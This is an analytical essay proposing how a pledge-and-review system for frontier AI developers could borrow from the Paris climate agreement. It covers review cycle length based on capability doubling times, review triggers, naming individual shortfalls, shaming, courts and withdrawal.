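In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that resemble parts of the climate process. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its mandate excludes military AI. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva the same month, lets governments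 share experience and discuss cooperation.

The *International AI Safety Report* is older. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It assesses the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage the risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The AI summits continue, with the next planned for Geneva in 2027. They have no permanent secretariat, and each host largely sets the agenda.

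| Body | What it could supply | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | An annual assessment with broad international backing | A mandate to examine individual parties, or military AI |
| International AI Safety Report | Detailed evidence on frontier models and safeguards | A mandate to judge whether parties kept their promises |
| UN Global Dialogue | A meeting where all governments can respond | Power to require a response |
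| Geneva summit, 2027 | Attention from leaders and companies, and a date for new pledges | A permanent staff and a fixed procedure |

None of these bodies has the job of comparing pledges with conduct. The closest equivalent so far is the civil-society tracker that graded companies on their Seoul commitments, but it had to rely on what the companies had published.

This job should go to a small review office with its own staff and access to company records, rather than to the scientific panel. If the panel declared a government in breach of its promises, it would soon face accusations of bias, and governments might start to fight over its membership and its science. The review office could use the scientific reports to judge whether the pledges are adequate, and present its findings at the summit or the Global Dialogue.

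### How long an AI cycle should be

Five years is a tolerable interval for climate change. At the recent growth rate of 0.8 percent a year, global emissions rise by about 4 percent between one stocktake and the next. AI capabilities grow much faster. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, then over a cycle of *T* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

With a doubling time of six months, the measure grows fourfold in a year and about 1,000-fold in five. If models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of a five-year cycle, by the end they could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work.

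Six months is within the range of published estimates. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at a little over four months for models released since 2023.

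| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 1,024 times | about 33,000 times |

The five-year figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks that are easy to score. A model that succeeds half the time may be far from reliable. Estimates for the best models are especially uncertain because METR has few very long tasks to test them on. Above all, a time horizon does not measure danger. A model with twice the time horizon may be no better at helping someone make a weapon, or it may have just become good enough to do so.

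Even so, the choice between one year and five does not depend on the exact doubling time. A designer can also turn the formula around. If the parties want the measure to grow by no more than a factor of *k* between reviews, the longest acceptable cycle is:

*T* = *d* × log₂ *k*

A limit of fourfold growth between reviews gives intervals of 14, 12 or 8 months for the three doubling times in the table, so a yearly review is a reasonable starting point.

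The review also has to be quick. Governments will spend two years on the second climate stocktake. In that time, an AI measure that doubles every six months would grow 16-fold. Even a report whose evidence is one year old would describe models with a quarter of the time horizon of current ones. Reviewers could stop taking evidence two months before they publish and list any important later developments in a short annex.

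Some pledges will have to last longer than a year. A company may need 18 months to build a secure data center, and demanding a new pledge before the center is finished would be pointless. The parties could review progress every year and change only the outdated parts of a pledge, such as the definition of a covered model.

### Fixed dates and triggers

A yearly review can still come too late if a much more capable model appears a month after the last one. The agreement could therefore also name events that trigger an extra review:

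- a model passes an agreed threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities
- the chosen capability measure has grown fourfold since the last review
- a serious incident reveals a weakness that other developers may share
- a leading party withdraws or cancels a pledge

Triggers save effort when little is happening and bring reviews sooner when a lot is, but parties have reasons to avoid setting them off. A developer that expects reporting a test result to trigger a review may postpone the test or choose an easier one. Governments may also argue for months about whether an incident was serious enough, and if starting a review requires consensus, the party responsible for the incident can block it.

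Fixed dates are harder to manipulate, because the review starts whether or not anyone admits to a problem. They also let testers, journalists and parliaments plan ahead. The safest design is to keep the yearly review and let the review office start an extra one on its own authority. An extra review should cover only the event that caused it and have a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, or the office will soon be conducting several full reviews at once.

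Such interim reports have a modest precedent. The *International AI Safety Report* published two short "key updates" in late 2025, between its first and second full editions, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

### A stocktake that names individual shortfalls

Suppose four developers each promise to give outside testers 20 days with every new model. The numbers below are invented.

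| Developer | Days promised | Days provided | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | Kept |
| B | 20 | 28 | Kept |
| C | 20 | 20 | Kept |
| D | 20 | 2 | Missed by 18 days |

The average is exactly 20 days, so a collective stocktake could report that the developers had kept their promise. Unlike extra emission cuts, though, the extra days that A and B provided cannot make up for D's failure.

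The review office would send D a draft of its finding and give it 30 days to correct errors or explain what happened. It would then publish the finding with D's reply. Governments could discuss the finding, but neither they nor D could edit it. When D made its next pledge, it would have to state what it had changed in response.

Beuermann and colleagues recommend something similar for NDCs. Under their proposal, agreed indicators, such as the share of coal in a country's electricity, would show which of the stocktake's calls matter for that country. A country with a lot of coal power would have to respond to the call on coal or explain why it had not. An AI version could require every developer with a model above a certain capability level to respond to the findings that apply to such models.

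The office should report separately on whether the pledges were enough. If users found a dangerous flaw in C's model a week after release, the office could recommend a higher minimum for everyone in the next round. A third finding would be whether each new pledge goes further than the last, which is easy to check if the parties have kept the same unit.

Naming individual parties would lead some governments or companies to refuse to join. Others might join but make easy pledges, as most players did in the Singapore experiment. The office can partly counter this by publishing the size of each pledge next to the result. If a fifth developer promised 3 days and provided 3, readers would see that it had kept its word but had promised less than anyone else.

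## Responding to missed pledges and withdrawals

No international body can fine a government for missing its climate pledge, and no rule stops a government from leaving the Paris Agreement. The limited pressure on governments comes from a compliance committee with few powers, voters, other governments, private groups that rate countries, and courts. National courts have come closest to making governments act. A California law already holds some AI companies legally accountable for their published promises. But more pressure is not always better, because a party that expects a penalty for missing a pledge may promise less.

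### What the compliance committee can do

The UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* requires the Paris Agreement's compliance committee to open a case when a Party has not submitted an NDC, a mandatory report or a required statement about climate finance, or has not taken part in peer questioning. The committee may not consider the content of those documents, so it would not open a case against a Party that pledged no emissions cuts but met these requirements. If a Party's reports repeatedly break the reporting rules, the committee can take this up only with that Party's consent. It cannot impose penalties in any of these cases.

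Once a case is open, the committee asks the government what went wrong. It can then help the government look for money or expertise, recommend an action plan, or issue "findings of fact", which formally record that a Party has not met an obligation.

The committee faced its first big test in 2025. By early April, two months after the deadline, 171 of the 195 Parties had not submitted a new NDC, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). Another 37 cases concerned missing reports. By July, 23 Parties had replied about their NDCs and six about their reports. They described shortages of staff, data and money, changes of government, and armed conflict. The committee reminded them that it had no power to move the deadlines.

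| Reason for the case | Opened in April 2025 | Still open in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No new NDC | 171 | 45 |
| Mandatory report missing or incomplete | 37 | 14 |

C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026) credits the committee's helpful approach with a significant increase in compliance. The timing of the submissions suggests that the committee played a smaller role. Only eight more Parties submitted NDCs between its April and July meetings, whereas 34 did so within three weeks in September, around the UN Secretary-General's event for leaders. Most of the late governments would probably have submitted without a letter from the committee.

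The hardest cases are 12 Parties that owed an NDC or a report and had answered none of the committee's messages by July 2026. Its members could not agree on whether to name them, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). They put off the decision in March and again in July, when they invited the 12 to a consultation. The public registry already shows which countries have no new NDC, so naming the 12 would reveal little beyond which countries had not replied to the committee.

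AI has no equivalent committee, so nobody has the job of writing to a company that is late with a document it promised in Seoul. Such a committee would be cheap to set up, but it should not have to vote on whether to name those who miss deadlines. The review office could publish a list of overdue pledges and reports the day after each deadline, and separately offer help to parties that need it, such as a small state that may have nobody to compile the data. A leading AI company could not give that reason for being late.

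### How voters react to a broken pledge

*International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) reports three survey experiments with American adults that tested whether a pledge without penalties affects what voters want. In the first, 2,230 people read about an imagined future in which the United States had either joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut CO2 emissions by 25 percent within ten years, or refused to join. Everyone then chose between pairs drawn from three policies: a 25 percent cut that would add $32 a month to household energy costs, a 10 percent cut that would add $10, and no action. A later experiment with 1,248 people used pledges of 10 and 30 percent.

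| US pledge | Prefer 25% cut to no action | Prefer 25% cut to 10% cut | Prefer 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

The 25 percent pledge had its largest effect on the choice between the two cuts, raising support for the bigger one by 29 percentage points. It also raised Republicans' support for a 25 percent cut over no action from 46 to 66 percent.

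When the government had pledged only 10 percent, fewer people wanted the 25 percent cut than when it had pledged nothing, because the smaller cut was now enough to meet the pledge. Tingley and Tomz call setting a pledge too low underpledging. When the government had pledged 30 percent (overpledging), neither cut was enough, so the pledge gave people less reason to prefer the larger one.

Support also depended on cost. The remaining experiment varied the price of the 25 percent cut. At $64 a month, a pledge of 25 percent raised support for that cut over the cheaper one from 27 to 63 percent. At $128, it raised support from 19 to 45 percent, still a minority.

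These effects are probably larger than a real pledge would produce. Each respondent in the pledge group read which policies would honor the promise and which would violate it, and few voters get such a clear reminder. Respondents were also choosing for an imaginary government. The warning about low pledges is still useful for AI. If a company promises testers five days with each model, the public may come to see five days as responsible.

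In a separate set of experiments, Tingley and Tomz found that criticism by foreign countries made Americans more supportive of keeping a Paris pledge (*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*). The criticism worked better against a government that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing. This is a problem for any review system, because the pressure is weakest on the governments that fail most badly.

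Astrid Dannenberg, David Victor and colleagues asked climate diplomats and scientists where shaming works. They found that it can be an effective incentive for many countries, especially those with strong political institutions and a public that worries about climate change. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, campaign groups and the media do it better than governments. According to an article on New Security Beat, critics need not worry much about driving countries out of the Paris agreement, because leaders can make their voters suspicious of foreign critics but will struggle to win popular support for defying climate norms.

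For AI, this pressure would be stronger in the United States than in China, because American companies and officials face elections, lawsuits and a free press, and the Chinese government faces much less of any of them. Companies also worry about losing customers, staff and investors, who can act faster than voters. Taebi and Safari (2017), in *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy*, argue that shaming multinational companies over their emissions is easiest to defend morally if it is also the most effective voluntary approach, and that states could help by persuading more companies to make commitments. The same applies to AI developers, since a company can be accused of breaking a commitment only if it has made one.

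### How fear of shaming changes the pledge

Governments know about this pressure when they write their pledges. Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, model a country with two parties, Green and Brown. The party in power sets the pledge, an election follows, and the winner decides how much to cut. A party gets this much from a cut of *a* at home:

*a* − λ*a*²/2

The number λ measures how burdensome the party finds cuts, so its preferred cut is 1/λ. A government that misses its pledge also faces shame.

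Suppose that λ is 0.5 for Green, 1 for Brown and 0.75 for the typical voter, and that the shame of missing a pledge lowers either party's utility by 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that reviewers always notice a missed pledge, though in the full model they sometimes make mistakes. If a pledge *y* is larger than a party's preferred cut, 1/λ, meeting it lowers the party's utility by λ(*y* − 1/λ)²/2. The party will keep the pledge if this loss is less than 0.5.

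| Pledge | Cut if Green wins | Cut if Brown wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

A pledge of 1.9 constrains Brown because keeping it would lower Brown's payoff by about 0.4, which is less than the shame of missing it would. A Green government that expects to lose the election can therefore still get most of what it wants.

If the pledge is 3, Brown would rather break it and accept the shame, because keeping it would leave Brown 2 worse off. Green would keep it. The typical voter wants a cut of about 1.3 and now has to choose between 3 under Green and 1 under Brown, so Brown is much more attractive than it would be without the pledge. A Brown government that cares mainly about winning may therefore make an ambitious pledge it does not intend to keep.

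Melnick and Smith illustrate this with the United Kingdom. Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged in 2020 to cut emissions by 68 percent by 2030. Less than three years later, another Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed some of the policies needed to meet that target and presented the party as the cheaper choice. The party lost the 2024 election, which was decided mostly by other issues. The case fits the second half of the model better than the first, since nobody has shown that Johnson made the pledge to trap Labour.

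*Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) presents a second model, in which voters don't know whether their leader shares their interests or serves a special interest. Making a pledge takes no effort. If only honest leaders made ambitious pledges, voters would reward them, and leaders who serve the special interest would copy them. Honest leaders would then gain little by pledging and would wait to prove themselves through policies that do take effort. In the end, both kinds of leader make ambitious pledges equally often, so voters learn nothing from a pledge, and leaders make no more effort on average than they would without the agreement.

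Melnick's model predicts that review makes pledges uninformative, and the other model predicts that it can make them too ambitious. Neither predicts that review always makes pledges weaker. But weaker pledges are a danger when a party expects to be penalized for missing its pledge, as some players showed in the Singapore experiment by making easy pledges.

Suppose a developer can certainly give outside testers 10 days with each model and has a 60 percent chance of managing 20. It gains one point for every 10 days it pledges, because pledges earn praise, and loses *c* points if it misses its pledge. Pledging 20 days then yields 2 − 0.4*c* points on average, while pledging 10 yields 1, so the developer will pledge 20 days only if *c* is below 2.5.

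If stricter review raises the penalty for missing a pledge above 2.5, the developer will lower its pledge to 10 days and always keep it. Compliance will rise from 60 to 100 percent, but the testers will get 10 days instead of an average of 16, assuming the developer does no more than it promised.

An AI agreement could reduce this problem by asking for both a firm commitment and a higher target. The developer would commit to 10 days, with consequences if it fell short, and name 20 days as its target. The review office would report on the target without penalizing a miss, and could raise the firm minimum once most developers had passed it.

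### Outside raters

Private groups don't need governments' agreement to judge individual countries, which the global stocktake is not allowed to do. Climate Action Tracker compares a country's targets and policies with the emissions cuts it would need to make at home and with estimates of its fair share of the global effort. It then rates the country on a five-step scale from "1.5°C compatible" to "critically insufficient".

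The group's findings get press attention. During the Antalya conference, *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much* (Fraser, Borenstein and colleagues, 2026), an Associated Press report, covered its verdict that climate action had stalled. A draft decision from the same conference, published by UNFCCC, gave a more favourable account, in which expected warming had fallen from over 4 °C in some projections before Paris to about 2.6 °C. The two accounts are compatible because, by the group's estimate, projected warming fell by a full degree in the first five years after Paris and has not fallen since. Governments chose the starting date that flattered their record, but the group needs nobody's consent and could measure from five years after Paris instead.

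Publicity hasn't been enough to change the pledges much, as the group's unchanged projection for the 2030 and 2035 targets shows.

In AI, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, run by civil society, found that only six of the 16 Seoul companies had fully met their commitments. Four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the ITU, which gives these totals without the criteria behind them. The criteria matter most for the four partly compliant companies, because deciding that a published framework is inadequate takes judgment, while anyone can see that one is missing.

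The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies in several areas, whether or not they made promises in those areas. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored higher than C+ overall. An index like this can expose a company that promised very little, but it is less useful for judging whether companies kept their promises.

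Ratings are easy to dispute because so much depends on how the rater weights the parts. Suppose two companies have these invented scores out of 10:

| | Published policies | Outside testing | Average | Average if testing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Company B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Company A leads on the simple average and Company B when testing counts double. Each can call the other method biased.

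Companies can also raise their score without reducing the risk. A rater who relies on public documents will give credit for a well-written policy that engineers ignore, and may mark down a careful company that publishes little. A company that dislikes its grade can point out that the rater is a campaign group.

Raters can answer some of these complaints by publishing their criteria before the deadline, along with the evidence for each score and the company's reply once scoring is done. When they change the criteria, they should score at least one year under both versions. They would also know much more if companies had to publish the fixed-format summaries proposed earlier, checked by a reviewer with access to the original records.

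### Courts

The International Court of Justice's opinion of July 2025, which limited states' discretion over their NDCs, also covered breaches. A state that breaches its climate obligations may have to stop the conduct, promise not to repeat it and, if the breach is shown to have caused damage, pay compensation. Any state can demand that another comply, even if it has suffered no special harm. The court added that states must exercise due diligence in regulating private companies.

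Although the opinion isn't binding, national judges can rely on it. Some had enforced climate targets long before:

- In 2019 the **Dutch** Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.
- In 2021 **Germany's** Constitutional Court found the national climate law partly unconstitutional because it said too little about cuts after 2030. The government then raised its 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent.
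- Also in 2021, **France's** highest administrative court gave the government nine months to take further measures to meet its target of a 40 percent cut by 2030.

The judges relied mainly on human rights law, constitutional law or national climate law. An international pledge becomes much stronger once it matches a duty that citizens can ask a domestic court to enforce.

Courts have been more hesitant with companies. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no legal basis for a specific percentage.

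The most direct way to hold AI companies to their published plans is to require compliance by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

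That sum is small for such companies, but a lawsuit can also expose internal records. The greater weakness is that each company still writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as the law allows, so the state also needs to set minimum standards.

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. A company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In countries without an AI law, consumer protection rules against deceptive claims may still apply to a company that advertises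 safety tests it never ran.

### The US withdrawal

The Paris Agreement lets any Party leave one year after giving notice. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026. It had already left once, in November 2020, and rejoined three months later under a new president.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the US withdrawal would add about 0.1 °C of warming. This estimate includes the loss of the US pledge but not any effect on other governments.

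When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other 194 Parties stayed, and all of them still had an NDC in force in July 2026. The Agreement has therefore survived the departure of the world's second-largest emitter, which was far from certain. It is much less clear whether the remaining Parties are trying as hard as they would have if the United States had stayed, since their new pledges barely changed projected warming.

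The exit also caused confusion in the records. In July 2026 the compliance committee was concerned that the public registry still labeled some NDCs as "active" for countries that were no longer Parties, or not yet Parties. The United States is the only country that has left the agreement. An AI registry should mark a pledge as withdrawn on the day its author leaves, so that a company can't keep benefiting from a promise it has dropped.

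A state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has some obligations. The International Court of Justice found that states outside the climate treaties have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. But a former Party no longer has to account for its actions under the Agreement's rules.

### When a leading AI developer or state leaves

An AI agreement would have few members, so losing one could do far more damage than the US exit did to the Paris agreement. The AI agreement's designers can't prevent a determined party from leaving, but they can slow its exit and make it lose more by leaving.

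**Notice periods.** AI capabilities could grow several-fold during a year's notice. The departing party should therefore have to keep reporting and testing until the last day, and any model it finished while a member should stay under the agreement's rules until it is retired. Otherwise a developer could give notice as soon as it began training a risky model and release it, unreviewed, a year later. A very long notice period would give more protection but might deter the most important parties from joining. A party could also ignore the notice period, but the others would at least know that it had broken the rules.

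**Benefits for members.** Members could share test methods and analyses of past incidents, accept each other's test results and favor members' products in government contracts. A company that left would have to repeat its tests in every country and might lose government contracts. Urgent warnings should still go to everyone, because withholding news of a dangerous flaw from a former member could harm the people who use its models.

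Trade restrictions would be a heavier penalty, and the climate experience with them is discouraging. According to UC San Diego, rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to consider trade measures linked to climate performance legitimate and useful, while others saw them as a risk to cooperation. Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries complained at Antalya about the EU's carbon border charge. An AI agreement would do better to include any trade measures in its founding text, with the same rule for everyone, than to let one bloc add them later.

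**Conditional pledges.** A party can promise to hold back as long as others do. This protects it from being the only one to show restraint, which is the worst outcome in the race described earlier. Before the Copenhagen conference, the European Union offered to raise its 2020 target from 20 to 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never raised the target, and the word "comparable" left plenty of room to argue about whether the condition had been met.

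AI companies have written conditions under which they may loosen their own commitments. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Conditions like these can allow one departure to end a whole agreement. Suppose four developers each promise 20 days of outside testing. A and B will stay as long as at least two others do, and C will stay only if all the others do. If D leaves, C follows. A and B then each have only one other developer left, so they leave too.

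The agreement would be more durable if each developer could lower its pledge by a quarter for every member that left. After D's exit, A, B and C would each provide 15 days, and all three would still be members when D's circumstances or leadership changed. The review office should decide whether a condition has been met, because a company that wants to do less testing can always find a competitor that seems to be doing less.
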